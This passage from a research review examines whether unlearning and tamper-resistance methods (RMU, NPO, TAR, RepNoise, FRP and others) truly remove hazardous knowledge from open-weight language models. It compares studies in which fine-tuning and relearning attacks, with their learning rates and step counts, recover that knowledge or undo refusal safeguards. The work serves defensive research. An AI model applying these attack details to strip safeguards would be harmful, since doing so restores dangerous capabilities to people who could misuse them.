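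One of the other 57 checkpoints could therefore be robust, though that seems unlikely. Each method's eight checkpoints come from one run with one group of settings and differ only in how long the method had been training. As training continues, a model usually forgets more but also loses more utility. A model that was both useful and hard to attack would more plausibly come from different settings. The team released 64 of the models, so other researchers can check whether any of them is robust.

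So how the team chose the settings matters more. They started from the original implementations and tuned each method for gradual progress across the eight checkpoints and a high unlearning score at the end. They did not tune for resistance to attack, and the goal of gradual progress is more about producing a graded series of models to study than about getting the best out of a method.

The team that did the tuning included inventors of ELM, RepNoise and RMU+LAT, which is somewhat reassuring because they presumably knew how to run their own methods and had no interest in making them look bad. Models trained with those three methods ended at 71%, 65% and 64%, no better than the rest. The team had not invented RMU, RR or TAR, so for those methods it is easier to suspect that an inventor would have found better settings.

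The eleven attacks are also not eleven independent tests. When Che and colleagues compared how well each attack did across the models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. In the table, the best tampering attack outdid the best prompt attack for every unlearned model, and according to the paper, fine-tuning was especially effective. The result for the strong methods therefore depends mostly on fine-tuning, and much less on the variety of attacks.

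The three tests in the utility score are general, so a method can pass them while seriously damaging the model's knowledge of subjects close to the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured such damage on Llama 3.1, also with eight billion weights, using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. RMU left perplexity on general text unchanged, but multiplied it by roughly 10,000 on the hazardous texts and by roughly 100 on neighbouring material that the model was supposed to keep. The methods that "kept utility" may therefore have kept less than the table suggests. That would make their failure under attack more telling, because they failed despite doing more damage than the score records.

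Newer methods are not necessarily stronger. In the same study, Ataee and Triantafillou ran twelve methods, and three recent ones (ATU, RSV and Obliviate) barely changed the model at the settings tested. Perplexity on the hazardous texts stayed the same or rose by about a tenth. A study that finds unlearning only hides knowledge could include all three and look much broader without having tested a strong method.

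### Three families and two kinds of fine-tuning

NPO, which had resisted attack better than RMU in the work of Łucki and colleagues, wasn't among the eight methods. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, included it in a comparison of twelve methods on the same model and the same biology questions. They sort the methods into three families:

| Family | How it works | Methods |
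|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven optimization | Pushes predictions on forget text away from those of the original model | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Representation misalignment | Disrupts the activations on forget text | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR |
| Rejection-based unlearning | Trains the model to refuse or to profess ignorance | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP |

They then fine-tuned each unlearned model in two ways. In-domain relearning used 100 steps on samples from the forget set. Unrelated fine-tuning used 250 steps on one of three tasks unrelated to biology: solving maths word problems, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each attack used one set of training settings.

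Both attacks weakened the forgetting, but in-domain relearning weakened it more than unrelated fine-tuning did. Among methods without special protection, the divergence-driven family resisted in-domain relearning best. Representation misalignment resisted unrelated fine-tuning better. For example, NPO lost its advantage over RMU on the multiple-choice questions under that attack. In the rejection-based family, DPO resisted unrelated fine-tuning best but had no consistent advantage under relearning. Added protection generally helped against both attacks, except with RMU+LAT.

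The weaker of the two attacks, training on film reviews, is arguably the more informative because a model can't learn virology from film reviews. If biology accuracy recovers after this training, either the knowledge was still in the weights or the training repaired the model more generally. The second explanation is a particular concern for unlearning methods that do heavy damage, since a model that has lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions may regain it by training on any sensible text.

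NPO heavily damaged the model's general ability here. Its biology score was close to RMU's (28% versus 27%), but its MMLU score was only 46%, compared with 60% for RMU. When Fan and colleagues asked for a written answer to one of the biology questions, the NPO model repeated a single meaningless string, while the RMU model produced a nonsensical sentence. They also found that RMU had rearranged the model's scores for the four answer letters so that a wrong letter scored highest, while NPO had pushed all four scores close to zero and made them nearly equal. Fan and colleagues suggest that the divergence-driven methods resist jailbreaks partly because the models have become bad at writing anything. This may also partly explain why they resist relearning.

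The comparison between families was also somewhat uneven. Fan and colleagues ran grid searches (trying out combinations of values) for NPO and its relatives. Members of the team had invented three of these methods. For RMU, RR and TAR, they reused the settings of Che and colleagues. Any advantage of the divergence-driven family may therefore come partly from fresh tuning. Because Fan and colleagues reused those settings, they also can't rule out that Che and colleagues chose them badly.

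The two studies also disagree about gradient difference. Fan and colleagues found that its family of methods withstands relearning better than RMU's. In Che and colleagues' results, the best tampering attack brought gradient difference to 67% and RMU only to 57%. Fan and colleagues used a single relearning setting, while Che and colleagues picked the best of many attacks, so the ranking of the methods may depend on how hard the attacker tries.

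Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They attacked unlearned versions of Llama 3.1, again with eight billion weights, at five learning rates. The accuracy of nine of their models on the WMDP biology questions is listed below for two of those rates.

| Method | Before attack | Lowest learning rate | Second-highest learning rate |
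|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| RR | 25.1% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 61.6% |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 49.9% | 62.9% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 62.7% |
| NPO+SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 62.6% |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 44.4% | 61.6% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 63.8% |

At the lowest rate, the order matched the one Fan and colleagues found for in-domain relearning. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO stayed at 51% or below, while RMU, RR and ELM went to 56% or above. At the second-highest rate, all nine models ended within three points of one another. The families seem to differ in how quickly the knowledge comes back under a mild attack, but hardly at all in how much comes back under a stronger one.

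TAR also looks less robust in these results. It withstood the attack almost completely at the lowest learning rate, but accuracy reached between 61% and 64% at each of the other four. At the second-highest rate, the attack took about 66 training steps, roughly twice as many as for RMU. The longest fine-tuning attack by Che and colleagues lasted 50 steps, so their figure of 36% may be low because the attack stopped too early. The two studies can't be compared directly because their models and training settings differ, and some of the accuracy that Rosati and colleagues report may come from knowledge the attack taught the model. The studies also share an author, Domenic Rosati, who helped invent RepNoise.

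Some attacks do fail on these methods. When Fan and colleagues rounded the weights of the NPO and RMU models to four bits, a common way to shrink a model, neither model regained any accuracy on the biology questions. This is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed, because fine-tuning recovered knowledge from models trained with the same two methods.

*BLADE* (2026) introduces a method of the same name, newer than any of these, and tests it on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, BLADE scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, judged by a language model, compared with 0.83 for a recent rival called PDU and 0.64 for NPO. The researchers then trained the unlearned models for one pass over the forget set and report that both BLADE and PDU "suffer under this attack". Because the attack used the forgotten material itself,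 the result is stronger evidence that BLADE is vulnerable to relearning than that it failed to remove knowledge.

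## Were the unlearning methods tuned as hard as the attacks, and should they have been?

The negative studies generally reported the attack settings that recovered the most knowledge, but they chose the unlearning settings by test scores taken before any attack. This matters little when judging one released model, but judging the published methods requires testing each one at the setting that is hardest to attack.

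### How much the settings change

Settings can decide which of two methods looks better. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning of particular people, landmarks, makes of car and fruits in models that answer questions about pictures. One experiment used LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion weights, to compare RMU with KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The score was average performance on the retained subjects minus average performance on the forgotten ones. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU scored clearly higher and KL minimisation seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL minimisation scored higher by a wide margin.

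Taken alone, each of these comparisons has a clear winner. Chew and colleagues review eight earlier benchmarks, five of which used the same settings for every method.

They tuned each method separately instead. For each of the eight methods that work by training, they tried four learning rates, and for three of these methods they also tried three values of one other setting. On LLaVA, the best learning rate was 200 times higher for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know (0.0002) than for gradient ascent (0.000001), and the other methods' best rates fell within that range. When they used the former method to make another model, Qwen3-VL, forget fruits, only the highest of the four rates worked, and the other three left the knowledge essentially untouched.

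Even this search was probably too narrow. Across the two models, 12 of the 16 learning rates the researchers selected were at an end of the range they tried, 11 of them at the top, so a better value may lie outside it. KL minimisation on Qwen3-VL is the clearest case. The researchers tried rates up to 0.00002 and selected that value, although performance on picture questions about the forgotten subjects had dropped by only 2.4%. On LLaVA the same method did best at 0.00005, which they never tried on Qwen3-VL. The two models may need different rates, but these results don't show whether KL minimisation is weak on Qwen3-VL or the search ended too soon.

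Chew and colleagues ran no attacks, so most of their results concern only the knowledge a model shows. RMU is a partial exception, because naming a forgotten subject was enough to reveal the remaining knowledge without an attack. At RMU's selected settings on Qwen3-VL, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a picture of a forgotten subject fell from 89% to 2%. When the question named the subject in words instead, accuracy was 84%, compared with 86% before unlearning. The researchers chose the settings using a score that weighted both kinds of question equally, so none of the RMU settings they tried did well on both.

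### Ways of choosing a setting

A second difficulty is that a method that forgets more usually damages more as well, so two methods seldom differ in only one respect. Wang and colleagues tried to even out the damage before they compared the forgetting. After unlearning, they mixed the new weights with the old ones:

mixed weights = (1 − m) × original weights + m × unlearned weights

Setting m to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the unlearned one. For each method, they used the largest m that kept performance on the retain set close to its original level. They then measured how much of the forget set remained using extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. If the model needs the first three words of a ten-word answer to produce the other seven, the extraction strength is 0.7.

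The table shows extraction strength on the forgotten answers (lower is better) for five of their six methods. The model is Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and the task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors.

| Method | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
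| KL minimisation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Either gradient difference or KL minimisation comes first in every column, though both are older and simpler than NPO. Small changes to training also had large effects. On the 5% task, limiting the number of updates lowered KL minimisation's extraction strength from 0.095 to 0.023, while extraction strength on the retained answers rose from 0.72 to 0.79.

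This ranking is weak evidence of which methods remove knowledge. Mixing in the original weights is a sensible way to equalise damage, but it deliberately restores part of the old model, which makes it a strange way to prepare a model for an attack. Wang and colleagues did attack unlearned models, by relearning among other means, but they did so to find a measure of forgetting that holds up under attack, not to rank the methods.

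Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, set a fixed search budget instead. They allotted 27 tuning trials to each of eight methods on the task of forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, using a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. (The settings they list actually come to between 20 and 27 combinations, depending on the method.) To choose among the trials, they combined a forgetting score F and a utility score U, both between 0 and 1, in a harmonic mean:

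selection score = 2 × F × U / (F + U)

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a model can't score well by forgetting everything or nothing. The final ranking also includes a privacy score, based on statistical tests that estimate whether a text was in a model's training data. This score is high when the unlearned model gets the same test results as a never-taught model, one trained without the forgotten authors. The table shows four of the eight methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model.

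| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Harmonic mean without privacy | Harmonic mean with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Including the privacy score moves gradient difference from first to last of the eight methods and SimNPO from sixth to first. Both rankings use the same eight models, so the tuning was identical and only the final formula changed.

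The selection rule also scores the never-taught model, the ideal that unlearning aims for, far below gradient difference. The never-taught model gets 0.31 on forgetting and 0.99 on utility, which the formula combines into about 0.47, compared with 0.87 for gradient difference. The rule therefore favours models that give the right answers a much lower probability than a model that never saw them would. Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the selection because measuring it requires a never-taught model, and a developer who already had one would have no need to unlearn. But a researcher who attacked the models chosen by this rule would be testing rather heavy-handed versions of each method.

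Papers also use "tuned" to describe very different searches. For RMU, Dorna and colleagues varied the learning rate, the layer and the coefficient c. Chew and colleagues varied the learning rate and c but kept the layer fixed. Deeb and Roger adjusted only the retain weight α, which the other two teams don't list among the settings they varied. All three teams tuned RMU, but none would have found a good setting that required both an unusual layer and an unusual α.

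### Why the attacker may search harder

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can't change the copies other people have downloaded. An attacker can study those weights, try one setting after another, and stop at the first that works. The developer had to prepare for all of these attempts in advance, including attacks nobody had invented yet. On this argument, a test that gave both sides the same number of trials would misrepresent this situation.

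Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) build their evaluation on this premise in *TamperBench*, a set of tools for testing whether safety training survives changes to a model's weights or internal activations. They assume an attacker with full access to both, and they report the most damage that any attack achieves at any of the settings tried. Averaging over attackers would be misleading, because one successful attack is enough to defeat the safeguards, even if many others fail.

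They do impose one limit on the attacker, counting an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no more than 10% of its original value. Without such a limit, the search can settle on attacks that badly damage the model. In one case it produced a version of Qwen3 that answered harmful requests, but the model's MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%, so its answers would have been of little use. This risk is smaller in studies of unlearning, because damaging a model that badly doesn't make it answer virology questions correctly.

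All of this justifies searching hard for the best attack, but not choosing the defence carelessly. Critics of weakly tuned unlearning object that a strong attack on a poor setting shows only that the setting was poor. They are not asking researchers to hold back their attacks.

In Deeb and Roger's formula, the attacker maximizes over attacks and the developer minimizes over unlearning methods. The search over attacks should be as thorough as possible. If each setting of a method counts as a separate candidate, a study that tries only one setting gives only an upper bound on the lowest value that the method could reach.

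A defender of the negative studies can reply that inventors know their own methods best, so if they want others to believe that a method removes knowledge, they should find the setting that does so. This is a good reply when the inventors made that claim. It is weaker for RMU, because Li and colleagues excluded fine-tuning attacks from its purpose and so had no reason to look for settings that withstand them. The reply also supports a more modest conclusion about current methods than the one Deeb and Roger drew. If the inventors haven't shown that their methods remove knowledge, then removal is unproven, but the methods may still be able to achieve it.

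It would be better to tune each side until further search stops improving the results than to give both sides the same number of trials. A method with two settings needs fewer trials than one with five, and 27 trials spread over three settings test only three values of each. Hossain and colleagues report a small experiment of this kind for the attacker. They ran 70 trials of one fine-tuning attack, and the best trials scored around 0.63 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Another 70 trials with a wider choice of training algorithms did no better, but using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 raised the best scores to about 0.7. The negative studies report nothing comparable for the unlearning side.

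### What a fair search would cost

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of an unlearning method and wants to choose the one that best withstands RTT. Deeb and Roger attacked each model at six learning rates and on two splits of the facts. The total is

20 × 6 × 2 = 240 attack runs

for one method and one dataset. Choosing the setting by its scores before the attack would require only 12, since the researcher would attack a single model. For three methods and four datasets, as in Deeb and Roger's study, the full search comes to 2,880 attack runs. Reading off the accuracy after each epoch adds nothing to the number of runs, because the same run passes through all six.

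These are large numbers for a small team, but feasible. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each of eight attacks on each of 21 models, which had up to eight billion weights. That makes 6,720 runs, 28 times the 240 above, though the comparison is rough because the runs differ in length. Computation was more of a constraint for their ninth attack, which optimises a string of artificial inputs separately from the weights. Each run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, and they tried it at only one setting.

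The researcher can also skip most of the 240 runs, because one successful attack is enough to rule out a setting. If accuracy returns to 70% at the first learning rate, the worst case for that setting is at least 70%, whatever happens at the other five rates. Attacking all 20 models at one well-chosen rate takes 40 runs on the two splits. If three models still look promising, testing them at the other five rates takes another 30 runs, for a total of 70. The total approaches 240 only if most settings survive the first attack, and the extra runs would then be worthwhile because the researcher would have found many candidates for real removal.

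Picking the lowest of 20 noisy scores in such a search makes the chosen setting look more robust than it is, just as picking the best of many attacks makes the attack look stronger. If all 20 settings had a true accuracy of 70% after the attack, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, because the two splits contain 314 test questions in total. With independent errors, the lowest of the 20 scores would average about 65%, almost 5 points too low. In practice the effect would be smaller, since all the models answer the same questions. Choosing the setting on some splits of the facts and reporting the result on another would avoid this bias, and Deeb and Roger had enough splits to do this, since their facts come in five.

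### Results across many settings

The resources required explain why nobody ran the full search in the negative studies, but some of these studies cover more than one setting per method. Besides their main limit of 5% on lost retain accuracy, Deeb and Roger report results for limits of 10%, 30% and 100% (no limit). Accuracy often came back even at these looser limits, which allow stronger unlearning. If the main settings had simply been too gentle, recovery should have collapsed as the limits loosened.

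This is good evidence against one version of the objection, that the attackers were too cautious in setting the retain weight. Increasing the unlearning strength can't test the other version, that a better choice of layer, learning rate or training length would remove the knowledge with little damage. Where recovery fails at the strongest settings, the cause may be general damage to the model.

Dorna and colleagues provide a much wider range of settings, though they collected it for another purpose. They wanted to find out which measures of forgetting one can trust, and so they assembled roughly 400 unlearned models made with eight methods at many settings. They set aside those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that had not visibly forgotten the authors. Then they trained the rest on the forgotten material for one epoch, did the same with never-taught models, and compared the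 gains:

relearning ratio = gain of the never-taught model / gain of the unlearned model

They cap this ratio at 1. Suppose the training raises a never-taught model's score by 0.2 and an unlearned model's by 0.4, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Both models saw the same text, so the text alone explains a gain of about 0.2. The other half of the unlearned model's gain presumably comes from something that was still in its weights.

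Dorna and colleagues made the comparison with twelve measures. The overall figure was between 0.40 and 0.70 for eleven of them, including 0.68 for extraction strength, which they judge the most reliable. The twelfth measure, the probability that the model gives to a paraphrase of the right answer, came to 0.98. By most measures, then, models that seemed to have forgotten the authors learned about them again faster than models that had never been trained on them.

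Here, unlike in the negative studies, more effort went into the unlearning than into the attack. The study tested hundreds of unlearned models with a single attack setting, one epoch at one learning rate, and the attack still found signs of leftover knowledge. That is strong evidence against the idea that the negative verdict comes from attackers trying more settings than defenders. But the overall figures cover all the unlearned models. Dorna and colleagues write that a "significant fraction" of them relearned faster than the never-taught models, which means that others didn't, and a developer would choose one of those others. It is unknown whether any of them would have withstood the attack at five more learning rates. The models also had one billion weights and had learned about the authors in a brief round of fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to knowledge from original training.

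### What happened when someone tuned the defences

TamperBench comes closest to a test in which both attackers and defenders searched for good settings. Its main experiments measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues score the answers with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful prompts whose scale runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. After the most damaging attack that stayed within the limit on lost utility, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 that the inventors of various defences had strengthened and released. Of these, TAR lowered the score after the most damaging attack by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model.

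Hossain and colleagues then trained their own defended models. They applied seven defences to three eight-billion-parameter models, mostly with the original papers' settings, and attacked the resulting models with the same 40-trial searches. On two of the three models, four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, and even these models reached an average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

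A critic could object that the defences had so far used settings chosen for other models and weaker attacks, so the team tuned two of them in three steps. First they weakened the attack, allowing at most 64 training steps and mixing only 2% harmful examples into harmless data, and ran 40 trials on the undefended model to find the most damaging version of this attack. Next they tried 30 settings of each defence against that version and kept the setting that left the model least harmful after the attack. Finally they searched again for the most damaging weak and full-strength attacks on the defended model.

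This is selection by results after an attack, as Deeb and Roger's formula requires, and it sometimes worked very well against the weak attack. With tuning, a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. A simplified version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3. Tuning also made the loss in MMLU-Pro smaller in five of the six combinations of defence and model. For Booster on the chat version of Llama 3, the loss shrank from 14 points to 8.

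The tuning hardly helped against the full-strength attack. Harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every case, with both the original and the tuned settings. Robustness to the attack used for tuning did not extend to a stronger attack of the same general kind. This is discouraging for developers, because tuning against known attacks may produce a model that resists only those attacks.

Still, nobody tuned the defences against the full-strength attack. The settings that did best against 64 steps with 2% harmful data may not do best against a longer attack with only harmful data. Repeating the whole attack search for each setting would take 1,200 runs (30 settings times 40 trials) for a single defence, model and attack. The team needed only 30 because it fixed the attack in the second step. The screening described above would also reduce the number of runs, since most poor settings should fail on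 the first few trials.

The failure of these tuned refusal defences is only weak evidence that tuned unlearning would fail too. Refusal training only suppresses knowledge, so a strong enough attack should succeed whatever the settings. Unlearning might remove the knowledge under some settings, which would leave the attacker nothing to recover. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate defences based on ignorance, although their tools allow it.

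The procedure does carry over. Large searches over attacks are feasible at this scale, and choosing a defence by its results after an attack can change those results a great deal. But the attack used for the choice has to be as strong as the one the developer fears. A negative study that chose its unlearning settings this way and still recovered the knowledge would be much harder to dismiss than one that chose them by an exam score.

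## Do methods built to resist relearning change the verdict?

The inventors of most methods covered so far chose settings by exam scores, without considering attacks. Other researchers have built methods to survive relearning. They attack their own models during development and change the method when an attack succeeds. If unlearning had failed only because nobody tuned it against attacks, these methods should withstand relearning in tests by their inventors and by others.

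### Preparing the model for an attack

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed RepNoise to stop attackers from training a chatbot to be harmful. They argue that gradient ascent changes what a model writes, while the activations inside it may still carry the information needed to write it. RepNoise works on both:

loss = prediction loss on harmless text + α × noise loss − β × prediction loss on harmful text

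Training on the harmless text keeps the model useful, and the subtracted term is gradient ascent on the harmful text. The noise loss measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. As it falls, the activations for different harmful passages become similar, so an attacker has to rebuild the activations as well as the answers.

The RepNoise paper reports six attacks on the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, using three learning rates and either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. Afterwards, a classifier gave the ordinary model harmfulness scores between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model scores between 0.08 and 0.13. With the same loss but no noise term, scores rose as high as 0.77, so the protection came from the noise. But the paper claims protection only against the kind of harmful text used in the defence. It also reports that RepNoise fails at higher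 learning rates and that its success depends strongly on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the attack inside the training. Their method, TAR, has five steps:

1. Unlearn the hazardous text in an ordinary way, by pulling the activations for each token towards a random vector.
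2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At several points along this simulated attack, work out which change in the weights would make the copy's predictions on other hazardous text more uncertain.
4. Apply that change to the model as it was before the simulated attack, together with a change that protects its performance on retain text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 750 times in all.

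The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. Maximizing the prediction loss after the attack instead worked badly, because the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then stayed low, so an attacker only had to keep going. With entropy, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps.

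TAR comes closer to Deeb and Roger's formula than any method above, since it trains on results after an attack. But the formula uses the worst case over all attacks, while TAR's training averages over six simulated attackers, which combine three choices of data with two learning rates.

Tamirisa and colleagues then tested TAR on the eight-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3. They used 26 attack settings for biology, each with 500 training steps, and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. The settings differed in the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights), the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, and whether the attack changed all the weights.

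| Model | Biology before attack | Biology after attack, average | Unrelated MMLU subjects before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR without simulated attacks | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The simulated attacks account for nearly all of TAR's advantage, and they also reduce utility. A lighter version kept MMLU at 62.5%, but the average after the attacks rose to 39.9%.

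An average accuracy of 35.2% across the 26 attacks could still include successful ones. For example, 21 attacks could have left accuracy at 28.1% while the other five brought it back to 65%. Tamirisa and colleagues say that nearly all the attacks left accuracy near chance. If so, the exceptions must have recovered much of the lost accuracy. They found that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights, and against some learning rates that the simulated attackers had not used. Most of the 26 attacks used one of the two learning rates from training, and none used a higher one, so they tested a narrower range of attacks than their number suggests.

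TAR's developers did improve it in response to attacks. An attack that switches between retain text and hazardous text had brought an earlier version to 58.7%. After they added a 64-step attack of this type to the training, the same attack reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell by almost ten points. This shows that tuning against a known attack works, but, as with the defences in TamperBench, we don't know how well TAR resists attacks that weren't included.

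Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Fan, Jia and colleagues introduced in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), is a cheaper way of preparing for attacks. A relearning attack moves the weights a short distance from where unlearning left them. Instead of simulating a whole attack, the method looks for the single small change in the weights that would undo the most forgetting, and trains the model to keep the knowledge hidden even after that change:

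minimise over weights [ maximise over δ ( forget loss at weights + δ ) + α × retain loss at weights ]

Here δ is a change in the weights no larger than a limit the researcher sets. The method estimates the worst δ with one step along the gradient, so it needs far less computation than TAR's 64 steps. In the later comparison by Fan and colleagues, which tested this technique on NPO, added protection generally helped. But the training prepares the model only for changes up to the limit, and an attacker can move the weights further.

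### What happened when other people attacked them

Deeb and Roger searched more attack settings for RepNoise than for any other method, and recovered as much knowledge as fine-tuning the original model did. Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether RepNoise preserves refusals by fine-tuning models, under five settings, on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Afterwards, 74.5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the RepNoise model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary chat version of Llama 3. The two models have different origins, so the small gap is not meaningful, but little of RepNoise's protection remained.

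Most of these five attacks used lower learning rates than those RepNoise withstood in its inventors' tests, so a high learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The harmful conversations came from a different dataset, which fits the inventors' warning that the defence covers only text similar to its training data.

The most detailed test of TAR by another group comes from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), who used RepNoise and TAR as case studies in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They warn that an evaluation can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found that prompts alone could bring back some of the knowledge in TAR models, and that the success of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the training examples.

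Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and confirmed both. The retain set had contained a good deal of hazardous text, so the training had protected some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. A fault in a widely used software library had also ignored the random seeds they set. As a result, their test attacks had presented the data only in orders that the model had already met in training. They cleaned the data, trained new models and repeated an attack with five different orders. TAR held for 500 steps each time, but between 500 and 1,000 steps the results varied. (The figures in the table above come from the corrected models.)

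Neither fault would have been visible in the published results or from the number of attack settings, since the same fault affected every setting. This case fits an observation by Casper and colleagues, quoted by Hossain and colleagues, that claims of resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps have shrunk to several hundred. Even several hundred may be too high for TAR, which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues undid in well under a hundred steps at one learning rate.

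Much of this evidence comes from retraining models on the same material they were meant to forget, which could have taught them the knowledge from scratch. TAR is meant to keep accuracy low even after such retraining, which is a stricter goal than removing the knowledge. Such an attack can therefore defeat TAR without showing that the knowledge was still in the model.

Nor would success have shown that the knowledge was gone. Tamirisa and colleagues report that where the attacked model stayed ignorant of biology, it had also lost its accuracy on the retain questions. A model that breaks when someone trains it on hazardous text may have held the knowledge until it broke. That could still be a useful safeguard, because the attacker ends up with a useless model, but it isn't evidence of removal. (Training on harmless economics text didn't break it. Accuracy on economics questions rose by five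 points, while biology stayed at about 30%.)

Other researchers have reported less favourable results for sharpness-aware unlearning than its inventors did. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, added it to several unlearning methods and found small, inconsistent gains, often with a loss of utility. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found that it made NPO slightly more robust at the lowest learning rate but not at the second-highest. One would expect this pattern if the protection works only within a limited distance.

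Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, ran a broader retest that is harder to interpret. They used fourteen methods, seven of them protected variants of NPO, to make a small version of Llama 3 forget 10% of TOFU's authors. They then attacked each model by training it on 20 of the forgotten examples and asking about others. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches the correct answer. After the attack, the protected variants averaged 0.41, worse than plain NPO's 0.35.

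Some of these models had hardly forgotten anything before the attack, so their apparent failure doesn't show whether the protections make forgetting last. On a combined measure of how much the models retained of the answers they were meant to forget, plain NPO scored 0.30 before the attack and the sharpness-aware version 0.76. Four of the other variants had forgotten roughly as much as plain NPO before the attack, and they scored between 0.34 and 0.37 after it. Those four comparisons are informative, and they suggest that the added protection had almost no effect.

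The same problem affects the retest of JensUn, which Singh and colleagues introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). JensUn trains the model's predictions on forget text towards a fixed target, using a bounded measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Singh and colleagues describe the forgetting as "almost irreversible". In the retest by Yin and colleagues, JensUn scored 0.71 before the attack, so that model had kept most of what it was supposed to forget. The complaint about badly tuned methods is justified for this retest, and its negative result tells us little about whether JensUn's forgetting lasts.

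### Changing what relearning can't easily restore

Three proposals from 2026 instead each start with a theory of why relearning is so easy, then try to make the changes that are hardest for an attack to reverse.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, start from how fine-tuning works. Each weight multiplies one input, and training changes the weight in proportion to the size of that input. If an input is close to zero on ordinary text, then training on ordinary text will leave the weight almost unchanged. Their method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), looks for weights whose inputs are large on forget text and small on retain text. For each weight it computes

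forget importance = size of weight × (input size on forget text / input size on retain text)

retain importance = size of weight × (input size on retain text / input size on forget text)

FRP then ranks weights higher if they have high forget importance, low retain importance and large size, and sets the top few percent to zero. Training on retain text should fail to restore them. The argument weakens when the attacker also has forget text, because that text makes the inputs large again.

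Chen and colleagues tested FRP on the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which was trained to forget 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU. They varied the attack's learning rate, optimizer, data and number of epochs. The table gives extraction strength on the forgotten answers for most of these settings. Unless otherwise noted, the attack used forget and retain text together for one epoch.

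| Attack | Never-taught model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
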